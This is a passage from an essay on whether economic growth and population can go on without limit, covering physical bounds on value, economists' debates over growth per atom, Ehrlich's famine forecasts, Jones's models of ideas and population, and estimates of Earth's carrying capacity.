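Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure welfare without real GDP. They start with the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died in 1836 of an infection that no quantity of the goods then available could have cured. They infer the value people place on the rest of their lives from how much people will pay to reduce small risks of death. They estimate that lifetime well-being in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual calculation from consumption gives about a doubling. But the estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on US Treasury bills, they estimate that well-being has instead fallen by more than half.

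### Which kind of growth the argument rules out

The finite-system argument works for consumption in physical units. Applying it to real GDP requires assuming that each inflation-adjusted dollar uses some minimum amount of resources. Near the reference year, that assumption is reasonable because a dollar stands for a definite basket of goods. Centuries later, a dollar stands for a long chain of growth rates, calculated from goods that mostly did not exist in the reference year. No physical law sets a minimum amount of resources for such a dollar, and the medicines example shows that the index can rise without limit even though every batch weighs a kilogram. The argument does limit real GDP if the list of goods is fixed, their quality-adjusted quantities have ceilings and preferences are homothetic, but these assumptions about people and products do not follow from the finiteness of Earth.

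This helps defenders of endless growth less than it seems to. If real GDP can rise 85,000-fold while people end up back where they started, then unlimited growth in real GDP does not show that people can become better off without end. That depends on whether welfare has a maximum, which we cannot determine from any index of prices and quantities.

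## Whether finite matter can yield unlimited value

Boulding's joke is about a finite world, but people might expand beyond Earth. Waste heat limits the energy they can use on Earth, while other planets and stars hold vastly more matter and energy. If the resource base can keep growing, the first premise of the finite-system argument is false.

### Expansion at the speed of light

Nothing known travels faster than light. If people expand in every direction for t years, they can reach at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years, which has a volume of

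(4π ÷ 3) × t³ cubic light-years.

After t years of expansion, this volume grows by a fraction of about 3/t a year, which is 3 percent after a century but only 0.03 percent after 10,000 years. After 1,000 years, the next doubling takes another 260 years, while anything growing by 2 percent a year doubles every 35 years. Exponential growth in the use of matter or energy must therefore end, however large the initial supply.

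The actual supply grows less smoothly. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, note that even light takes about 60,000 years to travel from Earth to the far end of the Milky Way. The next large galaxy, Andromeda, is about two million light-years away.

If the resources within reach grew as the cube of time, consumption could grow without bound even with a fixed ceiling on resource productivity, though at an ever lower percentage rate. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, so nobody leaving Earth now could ever reach galaxies more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. In the standard picture, matter also eventually decays and black holes evaporate, which leaves nothing to build with. Sandberg and Manheim accept that settlement could continue much longer if the expansion were not accelerating, but endless growth would also require matter to last forever.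 On current physics, the resource base is finite even with space travel.

### More than one world economy per atom

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Limits to growth* (2009) that value must stop growing exponentially too, because the number of atoms is limited. If the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy has about 10^70 atoms, so each would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living, one person living 10^140 times as well, or some mixture. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes this calculation.

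Holden Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, defends a version of the argument that assumes growth of 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, so each atom in the galaxy would have to support about three economies the size of today's. This assumes too many atoms, since by Sandberg and Manheim's figures only about 6.5 percent of the galaxy's mass is ordinary matter, which makes roughly 10^68 atoms. Correcting the count moves the date only about 200 years earlier.

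*This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, an essay on the Progress Forum website, concedes that 2 percent growth cannot last that long but argues that much slower growth could. If the galaxy can support k times today's economy, growth can average k^(1/T) − 1 a year for T years. The essay takes T to be 25,000 years, the time needed to reach the nearest other galaxy. Since the far side of our own galaxy is farther away, the table also gives rates for 60,000 years.

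| Matter needed to support one of today's world economies | Average growth for 25,000 years | Average growth for 60,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| One atom | 0.65% a year | 0.27% a year |
| One human body | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| Every human body on Earth | 0.30% | 0.12% |
| The whole Earth, as now | 0.18% | 0.08% |

The essay's own rates are lower, apparently because it used Hanson's figure for the solar system, 10^57 atoms, instead of his figure for the galaxy. In the last row, output per atom never improves, and all the growth comes from using more matter.

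Slow growth could thus last for a very long time, after which the essay expects the economy to grow as the cube of time. It adds that exponential growth might continue forever if trade between galaxies kept bringing increasing returns. That would require unlimited value per atom, which is the point in dispute. Such trade would also be very slow, since an order sent to Andromeda would take two million years to arrive.

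### Caplan's virtual reality

Bryan Caplan, another economist, disagreed with Hanson, writing on Econlib (2009) that economics is "about value, not matter". He predicted that people would have working virtual reality within a century and asked why growth of 1 percent, or even 10 percent, could not then continue forever in simulations. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, a shortage of atoms need not stop them from having what they want. He also doubted that anyone would care whether a simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

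Several readers replied that computers are made of matter too. The physicist Seth Lloyd, quoted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10^51 operations a second, compared with about 10^10 for the computers of the time. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach this limit within about 250 years. If it grew 2 percent a year, it would take about 4,800 years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power every two years for more than 600 years, even if it expanded at the speed of light.

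Simulated worlds therefore cannot grow exponentially forever in size or detail. In a second Econlib post, Caplan avoided this problem by imagining a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine. Inside it, he is a god, and whatever he thinks happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

One reason is that satisfying endless wishes need not give endless satisfaction. A reader pointed out that if the god satisfies his most important wishes first, each later wish adds less, and the total may approach a limit, as the total material did in the earlier example where each unit took half as much as the last. Hanson replied that virtual experiences might be enjoyable but were unlikely to be so extraordinarily good. His later book *The Age of Em*, as quoted in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent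 slowdown within one million years*, limits his claim about growth to "value gains of human-like psychologies". This makes the claim more plausible, because a human brain can hold only so much experience, but it doesn't address what a much larger mind might enjoy.

*Limits to Growth*, written for CASSE, a group that campaigns for a steady-state economy, replies to Worstall that nobody remembers a pleasure, such as drinking coffee, that became more and more valuable without end. This is good evidence about single pleasures, but Worstall could answer that people will invent new ones.

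### The number of possible arrangements

Many economists hope that invention will sustain growth. In his Nobel lecture, described in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), the economic historian Joel Mokyr divides the sources of growth into capital, trade and specialisation, better institutions, and technology, and says that the first three meet diminishing returns. Endless growth would then depend on endless new technology. Jason Crawford, in *It’s far too early to call “peak ideas”*, argues that ideas drive growth and that we are not running out of them. The science writer Matt Ridley, quoted in Solman's *A Few More Thoughts on 'Rational Optimism'* (2010), sees "no theoretical limit" to the number of useful ways to combine atoms, an idea he credits to the economist Paul Romer.

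Matter can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. A row of 233 coins can show more than 10^70 patterns of heads and tails, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. The number of atoms is therefore a poor guide to how many different things people can make. It also understates how much information matter can hold, which is why Unenumerated's *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009) objects to Hanson's use of atoms. According to Sandberg and Manheim, the galaxy's ordinary matter could store about 10^67 bits at one bit per carbon atom, but all the galaxy's mass, converted to light, could store about 10^105. If value rose in proportion to stored information, the difference would allow about 4,400 more years of growth at 2 percent a year.

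However, nearly all arrangements are worthless disorder, just as nearly all strings of letters are gibberish, as a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected. The history of growth supports this objection. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* discusses models in which inventors combine existing ideas, so the number of possible inventions rises faster and faster. Yet output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for a century, so something other than the number of combinations must have determined that rate.

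A fixed number of coins has a fixed number of patterns, and one of them (or several tied) must be the best. Ridley's claim is true for practical purposes, but it is false in theory if matter is finite and can hold only finitely many distinguishable arrangements, because the value it can yield then has a limit.

### What an experience worth 10^71 world economies would be like

Karnofsky accepts that an economy could conceivably produce several times today's world output per atom. This could happen if people discovered an experience that sold for 10^85 dollars, or about 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. One person having it would be enough to reach that level, and a human body contains only about 10^28 atoms.

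He then asks what it would mean to value an experience so highly. A 1 in 10^71 chance of having it would be worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A person who cared only about expected value would accept that chance even if losing meant immediate death. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, there would be about a 90 percent chance that they all died. The experience would have to be far better than anything a human has ever felt.

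In a more generous calculation, Karnofsky supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth a year of world output, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, the total value would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's economy. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be worth about 20 billion perfect years.

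The gamble is a poor test, because people do not value their lives in proportion to their incomes. World output per person has risen about fourteenfold in two centuries. By the same reasoning, someone living on the average income of 1820 should accept a 13-in-14 chance of death for a 1-in-14 chance of today's average income, but hardly anybody would.

Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. Future growth by a factor of 10^71 is about 236 doublings, and the past two centuries' growth by a factor of 14 is about 3.8. With a constant population, the future growth would therefore improve well-being about 62 times as much as the past two centuries did, a large but imaginable gain.

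But this reply changes what is growing. If income rises by 2 percent a year and each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, then well-being rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed percentage. Karnofsky says he means 2 percent growth in whatever is truly valuable, and his argument still has force against growth in that sense. It has much less force against growth in measured GDP, because a chained index can rise 10^71-fold without anybody valuing anything 10^71 times as much as today's economy.

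Karnofsky says that people who understood how to produce such experiences would probably soon arrange matter in the best possible way and approach the limit, instead of improving by 2 percent a year for thousands of years. He also points out that the present trend is only a couple of centuries old. He does not claim to have proved that 2 percent growth is impossible.

### Finitely many states, each with a finite value

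Sandberg and Manheim offer a more general argument, which does not depend on what we can imagine an atom doing. It has two premises:

1. The part of the universe that people can affect has only finitely many distinguishable states.
2. Each of those states has a finite value.

Any finite list of finite numbers has a largest member, so value has an upper limit.

The premise about states rests on a bound that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, under which the information in a region cannot exceed a constant times its radius times its energy. Storing more information takes more energy, and enough energy in one place collapses into a black hole. The bound gives about 2.5 × 10^106 bits for the Milky Way and 8.3 × 10^121 for the reachable universe. Since n bits can distinguish 2^n states, the number of states is huge but finite.

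Growth also depends on the order of events. As in the earlier example of food and music, real GDP can keep rising while the economy cycles through the same few states, so a finite number of states does not limit it. Growth is limited if the number of possible histories is finite, which requires limited time too. Finite energy and finite time allow only finitely many steps, because quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can change to about 6 × 10^33 steps a second per joule of energy.

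The premise about value is harder to defend. Some people hold that one human life is infinitely more valuable than any number of bananas. Sandberg and Manheim reply that in a finite universe, finite numbers can represent the same choices. Suppose there can be at most ten lives, ten bananas and ten blueberries, and that one life outranks all the fruit and one banana outranks all the blueberries. Score a blueberry as 1, a banana as 11 and a life as 121. All the fruit together scores 120, so a life always wins. (Their printed formula gives a life only 101, which is too low.)

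This works for choices between certain outcomes, but not for somebody who would give up all the fruit for any chance of saving a life, however small. Sandberg and Manheim answer that probabilities below some limit are not useful, because it would be irrational to bet on an event so unlikely that all the evidence the universe could supply would not convince you it had happened. This is the weakest step in their argument, since a bet can save a life even if the person who made it is never convinced that it did.

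Even if both premises are true, the limit could be extremely high. The galaxy's 2.5 × 10^106 bits could together store a number with about 10^106 digits, which growth of 2 percent a year would take roughly 10^108 years to reach. To show that growth must slow much sooner, Sandberg and Manheim assume a maximum output per person. If every 70 kilograms of the galaxy were a person producing 10^100 dollars a year, growth over the next 100,000 years would average only about 0.3 percent a year. They conclude that the economy can eventually grow no faster than a power of time, which is also how the reachable volume of space grows. But this holds only if output per unit of matter has a ceiling. They note in an appendix that the largest number a memory can store doubles with every added bit, so the highest possible value might rise much faster than the amount of matter.

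The common reply that GDP measures value, not matter, is consistent with both premises. The argument only requires that value depend on physical things, including what happens in people's brains, so that two physically identical histories of the universe always have the same value.

A defender of unlimited value therefore has to reject one of the premises, but rejecting the finite value of each state does not make endless growth possible. If some state had infinite value, people might reach it, but with only finitely many possible histories, value could rise only a finite number of times before jumping to infinity. Caplan's god needs such a state, but his growth of 1 percent a year forever requires infinitely many levels of value, and therefore infinitely many possible histories.

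Unlimited value would be possible only if current physics were wrong in particular ways. People would need access to unlimited matter, energy and time, or a way to store unlimited information in a finite region and keep using it forever. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot rule this out, since physicists have often had to revise their theories. But they note that the revisions have mostly added limits, as relativity did when it made the speed of light a maximum.

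## Why a limit on total consumption does not fix a population size

Suppose that the finite-system argument succeeds, and that the world can never consume more than some fixed value of goods and services in a year. Many people would conclude that Earth can therefore support only so many people, but the argument gives no such number. Take an invented ceiling of $160 trillion a year. It applies to population multiplied by consumption per person, so any of these worlds would reach it:

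| Population | Consumption per person |
|---|---|
| 16 billion | $10,000 a year |
| 8 billion | $20,000 a year |
| 2 billion | $80,000 a year |

To choose between the rows, somebody has to decide how much each person should have.

### What does follow about population

A ceiling on population does follow if everybody needs some minimum. If nobody can live on less than m a year, then

population ≤ F × Q ÷ m,

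where F is the largest yearly flow of resources and Q the highest possible output per unit of resource. With the $160 trillion ceiling, a minimum of $1,000 allows 160 billion people, and a minimum of $5,000 allows 32 billion. The finite-system argument requires F and Q to be finite but does not supply their values, and m does not appear in it at all.

We can make the ceiling firmer by measuring the minimum in physical units. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) wrote that "a finite world can support only a finite population" and put the energy a person needs merely to stay alive at about 1,600 kilocalories a day, or 78 watts. Dividing the energy supply by 78 watts gives a ceiling on population without any assumption about Q. It is therefore easier to show that population has a ceiling than that the value of consumption has one.

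But this ceiling could be absurdly high. Earth receives 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, which at 78 watts per person would keep about 2.2 million billion people alive, or four for every square metre of land and sea. If people could turn only a thousandth of the sunlight into food, the ceiling would still be about 2 trillion. Any lower figure depends on assumptions about land, water, crops and diet, and published ceilings differ in those assumptions.

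A fixed stock of resources limits the total years of life it can support, summed over everyone who lives off it. Suppose the stock can yield $160,000 trillion of consumption over all time. If each person consumes $20,000 a year, that is 8 trillion years of life, enough for 8 billion people for 1,000 years or 800 million people for 10,000 years. No population, however small, could live off the stock forever.

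Hardin concluded that population growth must eventually stop because the world is finite. This follows because people come in whole numbers, so a population that always grows by at least one person must eventually pass any ceiling. Consumption, however, can rise forever towards a ceiling in smaller and smaller steps. Hardin also granted that somebody could fairly argue that the world is infinite. He asked readers to treat it as finite for the next few generations, given foreseeable technology. That is reasonable, but to show that a limit matters within a few generations, he needed to estimate its size, and he did not.

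### Population and consumption can change separately

If 8 billion people each consume $10,000 a year and that amount grows by 2 percent annually, total consumption reaches the $160 trillion ceiling in 35 years without any population growth. Stopping population growth is therefore not enough to keep consumption below the ceiling.

A shrinking population can delay the end of growth in consumption per person. Suppose 10 billion people consume $16,000 each a year, the total of $160 trillion is the maximum possible, and the population then falls by 0.5 percent a year. If total consumption stays constant, each person's consumption rises by about 0.5 percent a year. After 1,000 years, 67 million people would consume $2.4 million each a year. After about 4,600 years, one person would be left, consuming the whole $160 trillion, and growth would have to stop. Abbot and Malani's scenario with a falling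 population ends the same way, although they also assume that productivity keeps rising.

The example also assumes that total output doesn't depend on the number of workers. The economist Charles Jones doubts this in *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), where he asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe on an Earth full of land and natural resources would have an extremely high income. Crusoe would have nobody to mine the ore or run the power stations. The $160 trillion is a ceiling, and a small population would probably produce far less.

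### Ehrlich's forecast

Paul Ehrlich, who lost the bet with Julian Simon, made the best-known forecast of overpopulation. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs". In the 1971 revised edition, he extended the forecast to the 1980s and added that at least ten million people, mostly children, would starve each year in the 1970s.

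Famine on the scale Ehrlich forecast did not happen. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) calls him "spectacularly wrong", which is true of his forecast. It reports that 29.7 million people died in major famines in the 1960s, compared with 1.1 million in the 2010s, when the population was more than twice as large. The 1960s are a high starting point because they include much of the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, and the comparison skips the two decades that Ehrlich was forecasting.

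The failure of Ehrlich's forecast does not show that Earth has no limit. The forecast depended on how fast population and harvests would grow and how soon population would outrun harvests. A driver who wrongly predicts that the petrol will run out by Tuesday has misjudged the size of the tank or the car's fuel use, but the tank is still finite. The failure is good evidence against particular numbers. Farmers now feed more than 8 billion people, so 4 billion can't have been the maximum. It is weaker evidence about how many people farmers can feed indefinitely, because some of today's harvest may come from depleting soil and groundwater.

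Ehrlich made the opposite mistake, using the existence of a limit to support a date. He calculated that if population kept doubling every 35 years, there would be 60 million billion people in about 900 years (more precisely, about 840), or 100 for every square yard of Earth's surface. Growth has to stop before then. Ehrlich then wrote that 900 years was too far off to matter and that "the next nine years will probably tell the story". His long-range calculation is sound, but it does not support the nine-year forecast, which needed evidence about food.

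According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation*, he later wanted world population to fall voluntarily to between 1.5 and 2 billion. He thought this number was sustainable and would let people choose between big cities and life close to nature. Someone who cared less about wilderness could accept the same physical limits and prefer a larger population.

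Whether a particular population size is necessary or only preferred matters because necessity can seem to excuse measures that a preference would not. In 1968 Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and Hardin denied that families have a right to decide how many children to have. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some countries.

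### People as a source of ideas

So far, extra people have only divided up a fixed total. They also raise it, because some of them have ideas. Only one person can eat a loaf, but everybody can use a recipe at once, so a discovery helps a large population as much per person as a small one. Jones models this with two equations:

income per person = A^σ

growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas, N is population and α is a constant. The exponent σ measures how much ideas raise income, λ how much extra people add to discovery, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Jones takes values from a study by Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that β is about 3 if σ and λ are both 1. The table uses these values and starts with income growing by 1 percent a year.

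| Population | Income per person after 100 years (today = 1) | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1 percent a year | 1.8 | 7.6 | 40 | grows by a third of a percent a year |
| Stays constant | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | unbounded, but ever slower |
| Falls by 0.5 percent a year | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | never exceeds 1.9 |

With a constant population, people keep having new ideas, so income eventually passes any given level, though its growth rate falls towards zero. With a falling population, income keeps rising but never passes a fixed limit. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet": living standards level off while the population shrinks towards zero. If new ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), a constant population is enough for exponential growth, but a shrinking one still leads to stagnation. In that case, with population falling by 1 percent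 a year, income levels off at 2.7 times today's, compared with 1.6 to 1.9 times in Jones's versions where ideas do get harder to find.

In the table, only the growing population has lasting exponential growth in income per person, and such a population is physically impossible. After 1,000 years it would number about 170 trillion. So if ideas get harder to find and only people can have them, a ceiling on population rules out endless exponential growth in income per person, whether or not resource productivity has a ceiling. Jones leaves natural resources out of the model. Growth stops in his Empty Planet because there are too few people to sustain it, whereas Ehrlich worried that there would be too many.

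Income has grown much faster than population growth alone would explain, but the other sources of that growth all have limits. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) attributes only about 20 percent of US economic growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more education, a better match between people and jobs, and a larger share of workers doing research. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, and the share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100 percent. Better education could replace population growth only if 16 years of schooling made each generation more capable than the last by a constant percentage, forever, and Jones finds no evidence that it does.

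In his model, parents value their own children but not the ideas those children might give to strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. A government could correct this early on. If it waits too long, new ideas add so little to the existing stock that they are hardly a reason to have more people, and even a government that counted every benefit could let the population keep shrinking.

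The issue is practical. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues report in *Is Less Really More* (2025) that two-thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population. In 1968, Hardin remarked that no prosperous population had held its growth at zero for any length of time.

### Ideas against shared resources

A smaller population leaves more land and minerals for each person, but also produces fewer ideas. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, compare the two effects. They add to Jones's equation a small rate at which people forget ideas or stop using them. Jones mentions a real case, reported by the economist Michael Kremer: Tasmania's small, isolated population lost technologies over thousands of years. With forgetting, a constant population no longer gets richer without bound. It reaches a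 steady income, which depends on its size:

percentage change in income per person for 1 percent more people = (λ ÷ β − resources' share of income) ÷ (1 − capital's share).

The estimates used in the calculation put λ ÷ β between 0.2 and 0.5. Natural resources' share of world income is small and has not risen since 1970, although population has doubled. With a resource share of 5 percent and a capital share of a third, halving the population would lower long-run income per person by between 14 and 37 percent. If the number of people had no effect on ideas, halving the population would raise income per person by about 5 percent.

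The result depends on resources staying a small share of income, as Eden and Kuruc acknowledge, so it need not hold at every population size. In the earlier example with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the resource share reaches 34 percent once ten times as much labour and capital works with the same resources. That is inside the range for λ ÷ β, so extra people might then make everyone poorer, unless better technology had reduced the need for resources by then. Eden and Kuruc's evidence covers populations not wildly different from today's, so it is little help in judging a population of 80 billion.

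Carbon dioxide is the most pressing case of a shared limit. Budolfson and colleagues compared a shrinking world population with one that stabilises above today's level. By 2200 the two differ by billions of people but by less than 0.1 °C in temperature, even if emissions fall so slowly that warming eventually exceeds 4 °C. Changes in birth rates take generations to change the number of people much, and by then each person emits far less. An earlier study found that lower fertility could cut yearly emissions by 35 percent by 2100. The two findings can both be right, because 35 percent of yearly emissions that are already small adds little to the carbon dioxide in the air. The larger population does have lower output per person for some decades, since children consume long before they work.

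Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, adds that a carbon-capture industry or a new power grid has large fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a smaller economy's output. This is a good argument about climate, where emissions must be cut soon. Forests and fisheries are different, because people will still need land and food after emissions reach zero.

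### Growth without more people

Jones himself suggests two ways to get more ideas without a growing population. The first is to find talent the world has wasted. In his 2021 paper, he asks how many gifted researchers the world missed because China and India were poor and because barriers discouraged women from inventing. Finding such people could greatly increase the number of researchers, but only once.

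The other is that artificial intelligence might help researchers or replace them. N in the equation for ideas would then include machines, and growth would no longer depend on births. In Jones and Tonetti's (2026) model, if machines take over every task, including research, income becomes infinite in about two centuries. That is impossible in a finite world, so the calculation shows only that the number of people would stop limiting growth. If some tasks always need humans, growth slows in the long run instead. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that the slowest remaining human tasks hold back the rest of production, so large gains have to wait until machines can do nearly all tasks. Machines also need energy and materials, so replacing researchers would not change any ceiling on total consumption.

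Horii presents his model, in which new goods arrive steadily, as an alternative to Jones's conclusion that growth will end. The disagreement is partly about measurement. In Jones's model with a constant population, income rises ever more slowly, while in Horii's model chained real GDP keeps growing at a constant rate.

### What "too many people" means

Ehrlich defined overpopulation more carefully than his forecasts suggest, saying it "occurs when numbers threaten values." He considered rich countries overpopulated partly because they used more than their "fair share" of minerals and energy. What counts as a fair share is a moral question that measuring the planet cannot settle.

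In *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, Cafaro (2026) states his moral premises openly. He holds that it is wrong to seriously degrade the ecosystems that future people will need or to wipe out large numbers of other species. He defines the world as overpopulated if people are doing either of these things, an unprecedentedly large population is part of the cause, and a smaller one would make them significantly more likely to stop. He concludes that the world is overpopulated on both counts.

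Cafaro's evidence of damage is strong, but the definition would work equally well with "consumption per person" in place of "population", because high consumption is also part of the cause and lower consumption would also help. Cafaro wants to reduce both. He stresses population for a practical reason: governments everywhere try to raise consumption, while most people choose small families when they can. This political judgement is plausible. Some of his evidence is less direct. He points out that wild animals have returned to parts of Europe where the rural population has fallen by 20 percent since 1960, but Europe's total population did not fall nearly that much. People left the land, and some of the food they used to grow may now come from abroad.

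According to Cafaro, the rival camps agree that 8 billion people cannot go on living as they do now with current technology. They disagree about what should change. Imagine a world in which 1 billion people consume $60,000 a year each and 7 billion consume $20,000, for a total of $200 trillion, while nature can sustain only $160 trillion with existing technology. Any of these changes would close the gap:

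| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Resource productivity rises by 25 percent | 8 billion people consume as much as before |
| The rich cut their consumption to $20,000 | 8 billion people consume $20,000 each |
| The poorer group shrinks by 2 billion | 6 billion people remain, as unequal as before |
| The richer group shrinks by 667 million | 7.3 billion people remain, with fewer rich ones |

Cafaro's "ecomodernists" would choose the first option, and his "ecosocialists" mainly the second, along with better technology. Population advocates like him want some of everything. The table also shows that the savings from a smaller population depend on who is missing, since one fewer rich person saves as much as three fewer poorer people. The claim that "there are too many people" leaves out this difference and any reason why the rich should keep their $60,000.

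Hardin saw that even a known limit on total consumption would not determine the best population size. At the largest possible population, people would have only enough energy to stay alive, with "no sports, no music, no literature", so the best number must be smaller. How much smaller depends on how people weigh wilderness against ski lodges, or ducks against factories, and Hardin knew of nobody who had seriously tackled the question.

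Philosophers' and economists' answers about which population size is best depend heavily on the values they start with. Suppose that total consumption is fixed at $160 trillion a year, that a life at consumption m is only just worth living, and that each doubling above m adds the same amount of well-being. Total well-being is then highest when each person consumes about 2.7 times m. This gives a best population of 59 billion if m is $1,000 a year, but 12 billion if m is $5,000. Someone who cares about average well-being instead would want a smaller population, as long as fewer people could still produce the same total.

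## Estimates of how many people Earth can support

Getting a population figure from a limit on total consumption requires assumptions about how people live and what technology they use. Ecologists call the figure a carrying capacity, which Nater (2026), in *How many people can Earth support?*, defines as the largest number of a species that an environment can sustain indefinitely. For deer on an island, it depends mostly on how much grass grows. It is harder to work out for people, partly because they dam rivers, raise crop yields and burn fossil fuels. People also live very differently from one another, whereas the chimpanzees in a troop have roughly similar diets and needs.

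### Land, food and water

In 1679 the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek made one of the first estimates, that Earth could hold at most about 13.4 billion people. He put Holland's population at about a million and Earth's inhabited land at about 13,400 times Holland's area. His estimate assumes that the rest of the world could be as crowded as Holland, which imported much of its grain.

Later estimates mostly replace Holland with figures for harvests and diets:

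population = land × yield ÷ food per person.

Suppose farmers grow grain on 1 billion hectares. Someone who eats grain directly might need 200 kilograms a year, while someone who eats a lot of meat might need 800, because most of that grain goes to feed animals.

| Yield per hectare | 200 kg of grain per person | 800 kg of grain per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 15 billion people | 3.75 billion people |
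| 6 tonnes | 30 billion people | 7.5 billion people |

In 1967 the Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit asked how many people photosynthesis could feed if water and fertiliser were plentiful. He got about 1,000 billion, which leaves roughly 130 square metres of land per person. When he allowed each person another 750 square metres for living, working and recreation, the estimate fell to 146 billion.

Researchers can repeat the calculation for water, energy and fertiliser, and use the smallest answer as their estimate. This avoids de Wit's mistake of considering only one resource, but it treats each supply as fixed. If water is the limit, people can desalinate seawater, and then the limit depends on energy.

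### The ecological footprint

The ecological footprint adds several demands together as an area. It counts the cropland, pasture, forest, fishing grounds and built-up land that people need to supply what they consume, plus the forest that would be needed to absorb their carbon dioxide. Dividing this by the area that nature provides gives the number of "Earths" in use. The estimate is now about 1.7, the same figure that Dasgupta used for humanity's demand on the biosphere. A population then follows from

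sustainable population = today's population × target number of Earths ÷ Earths now in use.

With 8 billion people and a target of one Earth, this gives 4.7 billion. Other assumptions about consumption and technology give very different results, as the table shows. The unequal cases use figures from the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026). He estimates that the richest tenth of people account for about half of resource use, and the poorer half for less than a tenth. I assume the footprint divides in the same way.

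| Assumption | Sustainable population |
|---|---|
| Everybody consumes like today's richest tenth | 0.9 billion |
| Today's consumption, with half of nature's capacity left unused | 2.4 billion |
| Today's consumption, with all of nature's capacity used | 4.7 billion |
| Today's consumption, without carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | about 12 billion |
| Everybody consumes like today's poorer half | over 23 billion |

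The fourth row is so high because the forest needed to absorb carbon dioxide makes up about 60 percent of the footprint. Without that part, humanity would use about 0.7 Earths. Solar panels and wind farms need land too, so 12 billion is a little high. A footprint of 1.7 Earths therefore mainly measures how much fossil fuel people burn, and a society can stop burning it without having fewer people. The footprint also barely reflects soil loss or falling water tables, because the method compares what farmers take from a field with what the field yields now.

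### Growth curves

A third method needs no data on resources at all. In the simplest model of an animal population, the growth rate falls in a straight line as numbers rise, and reaches zero at the carrying capacity, K:

growth rate = highest growth rate × (1 − N ÷ K).

Population then follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at K. A researcher can fit the curve to past numbers and read off K.

The method has a poor record with human populations. In 1920 the biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted such a curve to the American censuses and estimated a ceiling of about 197 million, which the country passed in the 1960s. In 1936 Pearl and Sophia Gould put the ceiling for the world at about 2.6 billion, which it passed in the early 1950s. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made the opposite error in 1960. Growth had been speeding up as population rose, and by extending that pattern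 they calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day.

In 1995 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen proposed a model in which the carrying capacity, K, changes along with the population, N. Each extra person adds L ÷ N to K, where L is a constant. Growth speeds up while N is smaller than L, because each extra person adds room for more than one, and slows once N is larger than L and each adds room for less than one. Biocultural Evolution's *We've Seen Our Carrying Capacity … And It Is Us* (2014) shows that this model fits population growth over the past two thousand years much better than a model with a fixed K.

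### Two surveys of the estimates

Cohen collected more than sixty published estimates in his book *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* (1995). They ran from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion. Some estimates were ranges, and the median was 7.7 billion using the low end of each range and 12 billion using the high end. The estimates had grown further apart over three centuries. Cohen concluded that the answer depends on what people choose, including how well they want to live, how equally, for how long, and with how much risk.

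In 2004 the economists Jeroen van den Bergh and Piet Rietveld analysed 94 estimates from 51 studies. The median was 7.7 billion, according to *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity* (Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues, 2026). The lowest estimate was 650 million, for a future with little technology and water as the main limit. The highest was 288 billion, for a future in which every country has the best technology.

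World population passed the median estimate in about 2019. A median is most useful when many people measure the same thing, such as the age of a rock, but these researchers answered different questions, so their median is not a consensus. Somebody who thinks farmers will have good technology learns nothing from averaging in an estimate that assumes they won't.

### The 2026 estimate from population data alone

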